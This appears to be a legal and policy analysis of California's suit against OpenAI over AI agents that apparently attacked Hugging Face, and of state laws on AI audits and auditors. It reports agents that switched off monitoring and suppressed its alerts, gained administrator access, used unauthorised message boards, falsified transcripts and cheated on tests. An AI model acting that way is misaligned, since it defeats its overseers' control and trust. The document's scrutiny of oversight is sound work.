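| Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days | 2 | OpenAI's public account or the outside report | Direct support, with numbers |
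| OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before | 3 | OpenAI's publications since the attack | Dates of earlier trouble, mostly on OpenAI's word |
| OpenAI did not follow its own policies | 4 | Possibly OpenAI's admissions about gaps in monitoring | Nothing, because safeguards were out of scope |
| Agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems | 5 | OpenAI's presentation at Black Hat, a security conference | Very little, because most of this was out of scope |
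| OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times during testing | 5 | OpenAI's statement to the attorney general's office | Nothing, because other incidents were out of scope |
| OpenAI gave thin answers to subpoenas | 6 | The answers themselves | Nothing |

The outside report is therefore strongest in showing that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the one point OpenAI does not seem to dispute. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news story, reports that the state gives figures of 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack, which match what Wijk and colleagues found. But the state could also have got these figures from OpenAI, whose own report drew partly on the outside investigation.

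California's case also draws on OpenAI's publications. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

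The figure of 80 is higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS. Bonta has spoken of "80 known incidents", and his office has called the attack on Hugging Face one of at least 80 "cyber incidents". But OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, which covers a wider range of events. Some of those cases may have been break-ins, while others may have been as minor as an agent opening a website it should not have reached. Only OpenAI's records would show which cases were serious.

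The state says it has asked for those records and received very little. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September. Press accounts date his subpoena to September or October, but the state refers to "subpoenas", so there may have been more than one. It says OpenAI handed over only a little public information, some "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. It also says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

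OpenAI may have reasons that it has not yet given in court. Companies often object that a subpoena is too broad or covers legally privileged material, and the usual remedy is to ask a judge to settle the dispute. Now that the state has sued, it can demand documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath, and a judge can enforce its requests. If an engineer can explain in a deposition what "lost control" meant in each of the 80 cases, the thin answers may matter less.

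In his weekly newsletter on 22 November, Bonta again accused OpenAI of having "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told reporters the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab had found. He said the company had responded openly since July by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and sharing information with Bonta's office.

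Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems broke into places they should not have. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor models under test, or written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI could cite this as evidence that its precautions were normal for the industry.

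Following normal practice is not always a good defence, though. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them then. The judge, Learned Hand, wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a precaution. If every lab had already found the problem, OpenAI would also struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. When each lab found the problem, and what OpenAI knew by July, could matter more than how many labs had it.

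OpenAI also uses the outside report as a defence in its reply. The report shows that OpenAI gave outsiders access within weeks, provided unredacted transcripts and invited them back when they wanted more. This may count in OpenAI's favour when a judge sets penalties, but it is a much weaker defence to the main allegations, because openness after an attack does not show that the precautions before it were adequate.

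### How an outside report could reach the court

The simplest way to use a report is as a lead, which doesn't have to meet the rules of evidence. Wijk and colleagues list what exists and roughly where it is: about 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the message board that OpenAI made on 20 July, a private report with the longer quotations, and passages that OpenAI removed, including some about how the unreleased model was trained. A state lawyer could turn that list directly into a request for documents.

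To use the report itself as evidence, the state would have to overcome the hearsay rule, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that their contents are true. OpenAI's own blog posts and reports are admissible because a party's statements can be used against it. The findings of METR and Redwood are not OpenAI's statements, but the state could argue that OpenAI adopted them when Pusateri cited the independent report. However, citing a report as a sign of openness does not necessarily mean agreeing with all of it. The state could also claim that the investigators spoke for OpenAI, but that argument is weaker the more independent they were.

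The transcripts could be easier to admit than the report. Hearsay rules apply to statements by people, and in 2014 the California Supreme Court held that a red-light camera's photographs and data were not hearsay. AI reasoning text might get the same treatment, although it looks much more like a statement than a photograph does. The state would still have to show that the records are what it claims they are. OpenAI could reply that its own agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, but Wijk and colleagues found the falsifications small and easy to spot, which would help the state.

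Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could also testify about what they saw at OpenAI, or give expert opinions on why the agents behaved as they did. California judges can exclude expert opinion that rests on unreliable methods, and OpenAI's lawyers would ask how much of the analysis Sol had done. The investigators could defend a count of messages by running it again, but would find it harder to defend a judgement about the agents' motives that relied on Sol's summaries. An expert who took no part in the investigation could base an opinion on the report but, under a 2016 decision, could not repeat its specific findings as fact unless the state had proved them some other way. A judge will probably decide the UCL claim without a jury, because the state's supreme court held in 2020 that there is no right to one in such cases. Judges may be more willing than jurors to give a flawed report partial weight.

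Lawyers can also use a report to show what a company knew. This use is not hearsay, because they only have to show that the company received the warning, not that the warning was correct. The August report cannot show what OpenAI knew in July, but it would make any similar incident after 26 August harder to excuse.

Two earlier outside reports, both by METR, could be more damaging to OpenAI. In May, METR reported that the labs' own agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, and in June it reported that Sol often cheated on its tests. METR did not warn of an attack on another company in either report, and Sol was only a small part of the July swarm. But OpenAI had seen both reports, and together they support the state's claim that the attack was foreseeable.

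OpenAI's internal records may be better evidence still. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents gained administrator access to a shared internal system on 26 June and were using it to leave messages for one another. Their traffic caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI then investigated, paused some tests, replaced the system and approved a restart on 7 July. Agents were using a new message board by 8 July. Most of these dates come from OpenAI, and the investigators' scope did not include confirming, for example, that the 26 June access was the first of its kind. The state would want to know who approved the restart and what that person had read.

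California does not let a party prove fault by pointing to repairs made after an accident, and OpenAI might raise this as an objection. But the rule covers only the repairs, and federal courts with a similar rule have generally admitted the investigations that led to them.

### Will labs stop inviting investigators?

A lab's lawyers could easily conclude from this case that the lab should publish less. The state took much of its material from OpenAI's own disclosures, some of which it dismissed as self-serving. A lab that had not disclosed that its agents could switch off monitors would have given the state less material for its suit.

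Three months before the suit, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their work might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. They stood by their conclusions. Still, an investigator who depends on the company's invitation has a reason to be gentle even without a lawsuit, and readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

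Fear of lawsuits leads many companies that suffer data breaches to have their outside lawyers hire the investigators, in the hope that legal privilege will keep the report confidential. This sometimes fails. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a report on its 2019 breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit in prospect. Some lawyers now ask investigators not to write a full report. An AI lab could take the same precautions. It would get little help from California's courts, since in 1996 an appeals court there refused to recognise a special privilege for companies' critical reviews of themselves.

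If access were compulsory, labs could not withdraw their invitations in response to lawsuits or decide which part of their conduct outsiders examine. The dates OpenAI set excluded unauthorised message boards that, by its own account, its agents had been using in training since May. No outside report gave the total of more than 80 incidents, and the state learned it only after Bonta's office started asking questions. But legal demands have so far produced little detail about those incidents, while six days of access by invitation produced a long and detailed account of one. Even with a subpoena, officials need people who can read a transcript and lab staff who are willing to explain how a dataset was put together.

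Air-crash investigation in the United States offers one way to combine the two. The National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and wreckage without an airline's consent. Federal law keeps the board's accident report, including its view of the probable cause, out of lawsuits for damages, but lawyers can use its investigators' factual reports. Under a similar rule for AI, Hugging Face could sue OpenAI over its losses and cite the number of agents and the dates, but not the investigators' opinion of why the attack happened.

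Under such a rule, a victim without money for its own experts would lose the most useful pages. The rule would also have to settle whether states can use the opinions when they sue for penalties, as California has done. Allowing this seems reasonable if investigators have a legal right of entry, since a lab could not then punish a harsh report by refusing the next visit. While access remains voluntary, the worry about candour is stronger, and regulators would do better to use outside reports mainly as leads and prove their cases from the company's own records.

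OpenAI announced its four agreements with outside assessors on the same day that California sued, so the lawsuit is unlikely to have affected their terms. It might affect the terms of later work, because METR's proposed test of OpenAI's monitors and Transluce's planned follow-up on release decisions both cover subjects close to the state's allegations. If OpenAI's lawyers narrow the scope of either project, that would be the first real evidence that the suit has made outside investigation harder.

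## The annual audit required by Illinois

Wijk and colleagues could study the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited them to. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI announced the attack. According to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar.

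### Who needs an audit, and when

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million in the previous calendar year. The operation count includes the first training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

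The revenue test could exempt a lab that does advanced research but sells little. Safe Superintelligence, for example, could train a very large model with its investors' money and not need an audit until its revenue passed $500 million.

The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. A lab that earned $400 million in 2027 and $600 million in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029 and need an auditor from about 1 April.

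Most of the rules that the auditor checks also take effect on 1 January 2028, so there will be little to audit at first. The act requires a company to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### What the auditor checks

The audit covers Section 10 of the act, which requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Section 10 also bans misleading statements about these subjects. The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so a lab could fail to report an incident and still get a clean audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the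 audit as covering the whole act, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) limits it to the framework requirements, which is closer to the act's wording.

A framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around the company's oversight. If the law had been in force in July, an auditor would have had to check whether OpenAI followed its published rules on internal use, which was outside the terms of Wijk and colleagues' visit. But the audit would not have covered OpenAI's other internal policies unless the company had promised in its framework to follow them.

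The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes under the act. "Materials" clearly covers documents but may not cover interviews with staff or experiments on the models, so a reluctant developer could argue that it need not allow either.

The company can also make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. These limits could conflict with the duty to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants' standards require auditors to keep records that would let another experienced auditor understand the work, which is hard to do without notes.

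### What the report contains and who sees it

The auditor must conclude whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The report lists the people who did the audit and any conflicts of interest, and explains the method and the information they used. The lead auditor signs it.

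Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions, which must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

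The attorney general can ask for access to the report, but only "with redactions". So if the auditor finds that a lab skipped a biological test, the attorney general might learn that the lab skipped a test but not which one.

The Illinois General Assembly nevertheless exempted unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests, which suggests it expected officials to hold them at times. The act gives the attorney general no special power to demand these documents, but the state could seek them through the court in a lawsuit. The unredacted report should still exist then, because the developer must keep it for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

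### Is an adverse audit a violation?

An adverse audit is not itself a violation, but it can be evidence of one. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The act lists the failures that lead to a penalty:

- not publishing or sending a required document
- making a misleading statement that Section 10 bans
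- not having the required audit
- not reporting a critical safety incident
- not complying with the developer's own framework.

The last item gives the audit most of its legal force. For example, the invented lab whose head of safety signed three days after the launch would have broken its framework. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for that violation, or up to $7 million for three late signatures if the court counted each separately. The lab could face a penalty even if the auditor concluded that it had substantially complied, because the penalty clause does not require the breach to be material.

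Some adverse findings carry no penalty. For example, a developer must review its framework every year, but skipping the review would lead to a penalty only if the developer had committed to the review in the framework.

A clean audit is not a formal defence, but it could help a company accused of misleading the public about its compliance, because the ban on misleading statements does not apply to reasonable statements made in good faith. An adverse audit makes that defence harder. A lab's summary that described a critical report as a success could itself be a violation.

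The penalties are small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The maximum penalty for skipping a first audit is no larger than the lowest cost that Brundage and colleagues expect for an AAL-2 audit. A lab might worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit under another law. The act does not let private citizens sue for violations, but it preserves their other legal rights, so an injured person could cite a published audit in a negligence case.

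### The company writes the criteria

The biggest weakness of the Illinois audit is that the auditor judges the developer against a framework the developer wrote. The act specifies which subjects the framework must cover but sets almost no minimum for what the developer must promise on each. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives a typical example of a commitment that nobody can usefully audit: "we may also solicit external expert input".

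Suppose two labs each release four models in 2028. Lab A's framework says, "We may consult outside experts on biological risk where appropriate." Lab B's says, "Before every release, outside experts will have at least ten working days to test the model for biological risk." Lab A consults nobody, while Lab B gives its experts ten days with each of the first three models but only eight with the fourth, because a competitor has announced an early launch.

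Lab A's auditor finds no deviation, because the word "may" in the lab's framework allows it to consult nobody. Lab B's auditor reports that the lab broke its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. Lab A has the better audit even though its models got no outside testing and Lab B's got 38 days.

Lab B's lawyers would probably advise it to replace "at least ten working days" with "adequate time". The act would allow this if Lab B published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Lab B could therefore change the rule, release a model the next day and publish the change three weeks later.

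The risk of an adverse finding also grows with the number of precise promises a lab makes. If a lab has a 95% chance of keeping each promise in a given year, and the promises are independent, it has a 40% chance of breaking at least one of ten. With 40 promises, the chance rises to 87%. A careful lab could therefore expect an adverse finding in most years because it had made many promises.

In practice the attorney general might not sue over two missing days of testing, and an auditor might call the lapse immaterial. Lab B could also keep its ten-day rule in an internal policy, where it would still protect the public. But the auditor would then have no duty to check it, and nobody outside the lab would know if it dropped the rule.

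### Can publication improve the frameworks?

Supporters of the law can reply that anyone will be able to compare the two frameworks. A hospital choosing between the labs, or a journalist, could ask Lab A why it does not promise outside testing, and legislators could make Lab B's rule the minimum for all labs. From 2029 the emergency management agency must report on the law and recommend changes every year, which gives the state a regular occasion to make such a change.

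The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also argues that the modest scope makes the audit feasible now. Experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe, but an auditor can check whether a company did what it promised. A company that had to prove compliance with a vague framework might also find that its own staff did not know what the rules were.

This reply is right that publication makes improvement possible, but the frameworks that Zhu studied were already public, and most of the traced changes weakened them. Similarly, the FTC can sue a company that breaks its own online privacy policy, but many policies are so broad that they are hard to break.

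A law could reduce the problem by requiring precise commitments. A draft of New York's frontier AI law would have made developers state their requirements in enough detail for a third party to readily check whether they had followed them. Lab A's sentence, which requires nothing, could hardly have met that rule. Illinois has no such rule. The attorney general could argue that an empty framework does not "describe" the company's approach and so does not comply, but Lab A's sentence would probably defeat that argument.

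### How New York lost its audit

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, included an audit requirement when Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025. Much of the requirement's wording is close to what Illinois later adopted, but the New York bill would have let the state's attorney general see the unredacted audit report on request. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, had written in a memo that labs should have a safety plan and get a third party to review it.

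According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, a bill tracker, the senate's final version dates from 9 June 2025, and the senate passed it three days later. The version that the New York State Senate passed contained neither the audit nor the rule on precise commitments. (The NYU Stern Center writes that New York "initially passed" an audit requirement, but it had gone before the vote.)

The printed bills do not record who asked for the change, but industry groups lobbied against the bill. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one group had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in the state that year.

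The bill lost more of its provisions in December. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that the governor had proposed replacing the whole text with California's SB 53, almost word for word. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she and Bores then agreed to keep some of the original, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. She signed the bill on 19 December, on the understanding that legislators would pass the agreed changes in 2026.

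| Version | Annual audit | Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Maximum penalty, first and later violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as introduced, March 2025 | Yes | Yes | 5% and 15% of the cost of computing power used in training |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | No | Yes | $10 million and $30 million |
| RAISE Act as finally agreed | No | No | $1 million and $3 million |
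| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | No | $1 million and $3 million |

The first version would have allowed a $100 million penalty for a first violation by a lab that had spent $2 billion on training, a hundred times the final figure.

New York's Department of Financial Services will have an office to oversee the law, and MultiState reports that the department can write regulations and consider further publication requirements. The Illinois act gives its agency no comparable power. The large labs will probably publish one framework for all three states, so if New York required more detail, Illinois auditors might check that detail too.

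### Supporters and opponents in Illinois

The Illinois bill passed the senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that legislators amended it to include recommendations and requests from Anthropic, the emergency management agency, a group called Secure AI and senate Republicans. The amendments also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

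The two labs' support may show that they accept outside scrutiny, but they also risked little by giving it. They already publish frameworks, and the law lets them choose what to promise and which auditor to hire. An advocate quoted in the same report called the bill a positive step but a low baseline.

Some developers might have preferred a rival bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February. It would have shielded a developer from liability for catastrophic harm that the developer did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers could then have used documents they wrote themselves as a defence, without any audit. Cunningham later co-sponsored SB 315.

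Trade associations led the opposition. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) testified for NetChoice that the audit was an "impossible compliance obligation" on an unrealistic timeline. NetChoice (2026) also complained that terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and "meaningful human oversight" were too vague to measure. The first phrase does not appear in the enacted law, and the second appears only in the definition of catastrophic risk. In June, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2026), asked the governor to veto the bill, citing practical problems with the audits.

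A more serious objection was that no national standards or certifications exist. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that TechNet, another trade group, warned that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". John Curran, a Republican senator, objected that an early draft would have let his next-door neighbour be an auditor. Legislators then added rules on who could conduct the audits, and Curran became a co-sponsor.

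### What the law leaves undefined

Someone with no relevant expertise could no longer do the audit alone, but the rules on who can be an auditor are still loose. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could perhaps qualify by having hired two former lab researchers as contractors. Illinois has no register or licence for auditors.

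The independence rule bans any "financial interest" between the company and the auditor, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", so the ban could cover shares but not consulting contracts like Arthur Andersen's with Enron. It is also unclear whether free API credits, like those METR used in the Hugging Face investigation, count as permitted payment. If an individual auditor owns shares in the company, the report must disclose the conflict, but the act does not clearly ban that person from the audit team.

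In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements, and AI safety has no equivalent. The act also does not specify whether the audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance, so one auditor might interview a few managers while another rebuilds the lab's test results from its logs, and both could report substantial compliance.

"Substantially complied" is just as open to interpretation. A lab that kept 38 of its 40 commitments may seem to qualify, but the two it broke could be its only commitments to test for biological weapons.

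### What could be settled before 2028

The emergency management agency could define these terms in non-binding guidance, or legislators could amend the act in 2027. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes work in other states that Illinois could draw on. Virginia has told a commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, and California is setting up a register and standards. The coalition also suggests the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk management framework as a baseline.

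Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before the law requires one. Companies that signed the White House Accord are due to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, a year before the Illinois requirement starts, and could use that audit as the trial. If several published their audit's method and the reasons for each judgement, Illinois might have the beginnings of a common standard, though the companies would have chosen the first examples themselves.

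### Federal attempts to override state laws

A federal law could override the audit requirement before the first audit takes place. In 2025, supporters of a moratorium on state AI rules failed to get it into the annual defence bill, as David Dayen reported in The American Prospect. That December, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at undercutting state AI laws, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, so the administration would need Congress or the courts to block the Illinois act. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed the act despite the administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

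A company could also claim that the act unconstitutionally burdens trade between states. New York limited its law to models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, which MultiState thinks could help defend the law against such a claim. Illinois put a similar limit on its registration duty but not on the audit. The argument is far from certain to succeed, since in 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork even though nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states.

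The act also lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state agency designates it as equivalent. The federal document must require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. According to Morrison Foerster, California and New York do not impose this condition. The White House Accord would probably not qualify, because it is voluntary and its four promises do not include incident reporting.

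If a federal document qualified and a developer chose to rely on it, breaking the federal standard would also violate the Illinois act. The Illinois attorney general could then seek penalties for breaches of federal guidance that no federal agency could enforce.

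## California's rules for AI auditors

In September 2026 California became the first state to regulate AI auditors, but it does not require frontier developers to hire one. Illinois, by contrast, will require an annual audit but has loose rules on who may do it.

### SB 53, a law without an audit

California's main law on frontier AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to the same large developers as the Illinois act does. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers.

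Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The hypothetical lab whose head of safety signed three days late would face a similar penalty to the one in Illinois, because it broke its own framework. But no auditor would check the signature, so the state would probably learn of the violation only from an employee.

According to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a July hearing, an earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The attorney general would have received the results. The bill passed without this requirement. The committee lists three other AI bills, on companion chatbots and health care, that included audits in earlier versions but not in later ones. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which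 included annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

To explain this record, the committee drew on a letter from business groups, who called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it had no standards for audits or for auditors' conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, and how. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that begin to set those rules.

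### AB 1405: registration

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law.

An audit of the invented lab's release rule would count as a covered audit, because SB 53 requires the lab to follow its framework. METR's test of Sol probably would not, because METR did not examine OpenAI's controls. Most outside testing of frontier models so far would therefore remain unregulated. But a nonprofit that did a covered audit for free would still have to register, because the ban applies to conducting audits as well as selling them.

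To register, an auditor gives the agency its contact details, a list of the California laws it audits under, any accreditations, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and an operating procedure that names the standards it uses. Auditors do not have to pass an exam or have a minimum amount of experience. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

The rules on the audit itself are stricter. The auditor must give the company a signed and dated report that covers:

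- the scope, objectives and results, with the documents behind the results
- measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether the company followed its internal safety standards, if they are within the scope
- the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access.

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research and Transluce let the assessors disclose what they could not see. A registered auditor in California will have to report such gaps. This could be especially useful to an enforcer, because a company that relies on a clean audit in court could face questions about what it withheld.

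The audit report goes only to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The Assembly committee notes that Anthropic's June policy proposal was more open, since evaluators would publish a review of a developer's risk report and could generally publish their concerns about the developer's conduct.

The auditor must keep the report and the evidence for at least ten years, while the state has four years to bring an unfair competition claim like the one against OpenAI. A lawyer who cannot get a document from a lab might be able to subpoena it from the auditor.

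### Independence, and the exemption for accountants

An auditor may not take the work if the auditor has a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee does not count as such a relationship. An auditor also may not evaluate a control or system that it materially designed, built or operated for the company. For example, a consultant that wrote a lab's monitoring rules could not audit them.

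For 12 months after leaving a company, a former employee may not audit any subject for which they had material responsibility there. A researcher who ran a lab's biology tests and left in March 2029 could not audit those tests until March 2030, but could audit another lab's tests immediately.

The rule for auditors who move to the company they audit is weaker. They may not seek or accept a job there during the audit. Earlier versions of the bill also banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the signed law lets them apply as soon as the audit ends. Labs pay far more than most evaluators can, so this may be the law's most important gap.

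Licensed accountants count as meeting the law's requirements on reports and independence if they follow their profession's own standards. If the agency finds that an accountant broke the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. For other auditors, the agency can investigate a complaint itself, remove the auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. AB 1405 sets no fines.

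### SB 813: the state credential

SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, called Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs). According to the signed text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must show the Government Operations Agency its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency will write the detailed criteria and must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO can accept a market-rate fee from those companies as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

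In Homewood and colleagues' terms, an auditor registered under AB 1405 does compliance reviews, while an IVO is credentialed for work closer to an adequacy review. For instance, an IVO could tell the invented lab that a 95% refusal threshold is too low for biology and explain which measurements led it to that view. But SB 813 doesn't require the lab to act on that view, and it creates no certificate for the model.

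The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's status. The grounds it must consider are failure to follow appropriate standards, material misstatements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. The 2025 draft would also have let the state revoke a certifier's status if a product it had certified caused significant harm. The signed law omits this ground, so an IVO that approves a dangerous model in good faith may keep its credential.

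Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but not on what its assessments found. The Assembly committee describes a draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan under which licensed IVOs would check large frontier developers twice a year. A federal centre would receive the results and could refer cases for enforcement.

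### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 gives companies that choose to be audited one modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A law firm writing on Mondaq considers the phrase's meaning unclear but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

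The benefit depends on the audit standard rather than the auditor, so a company does not seem to need an IVO to get it. It is also unclear which standards qualify. A summer 2026 version of the bill required a state commission to develop them, but the signed law only requires the agency to consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs. Until the agency publishes a list, a company cannot be sure that its audit counts.

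The clause can also hurt the company. If an auditor warned that a filter was failing and the company did nothing, the audit is just as relevant to the injured person's case. Courts already treat compliance with industry custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as conclusive proof, so the clause may do little more than make it harder for either side to keep an audit out of evidence.

Companies would have gained much more from the first AI version of SB 813, in March 2025. It would have had the attorney general designate private certifiers called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Their certificate would have given a company an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the claimant proves every part of it. The table shows how the benefit changed, using an invented case in which an audited medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose and injures a patient.

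| Version | Effect of the certificate or audit | What happens to the patient's claim |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Affirmative defence | It fails, however careless the company was, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption that the company took reasonable care | It can succeed if the patient's evidence overcomes the presumption |
| January 2026 | None | The court applies the ordinary rules |
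| Signed law, September 2026 | Relevant but not conclusive | The jury weighs the audit with the other evidence |

The May version would have changed less than it seems, because someone suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness. Still, telling a jury to presume that the company was careful could influence its decision. By January, the bill called for a state commission to designate IVOs, according to *SB 813*, a California Legislature floor analysis. The bill no longer included the presumption. An Assembly committee added the present wording in July, after comments from interested groups.

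### The arguments over a legal shield

Supporters of a shield could argue that protection from lawsuits would give companies a reason to pay for voluntary audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a basic frontier audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the audit also creates a record that the company's opponents can use. The law firm Pillsbury called the first version a "certification shield" and described it as a public-private alternative to direct government regulation.

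The strongest criticism came from the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813* (2025). It argued that companies that cannot be sued have less reason to be careful, and that the people they injure have to bear losses that were not their fault. The committee also doubted the certifiers. The bill set no threshold for their independence from the AI industry, would have had them audit their own independence, and would not have let the attorney general change their plans. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which often disagree about liability, both opposed the bill.

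American law gives the makers of some products similar protection. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that makers of medical devices with full federal approval are protected from many injury claims under state law. But a public agency grants that approval, and the court noted that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application. Under the March 2025 version, a private body could have given a company comparable protection after a much shallower review.

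The dispute is largely about how well a certificate reflects the care a company took. Letting the certificate decide a lawsuit might be reasonable if auditors could see everything, including what the company did after the audit, but current audits are far more limited. The audit levels that Brundage and colleagues consider feasible today assume that the company is not trying to deceive the auditor, so a strong legal shield would protect some companies that had misled their certifier. The signed law avoids this problem but gives companies little reason to pay for an audit.

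### The executive order

On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reported that the agency must publish its IVO requirements by 1 May 2027, eight months before the date in the law, and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

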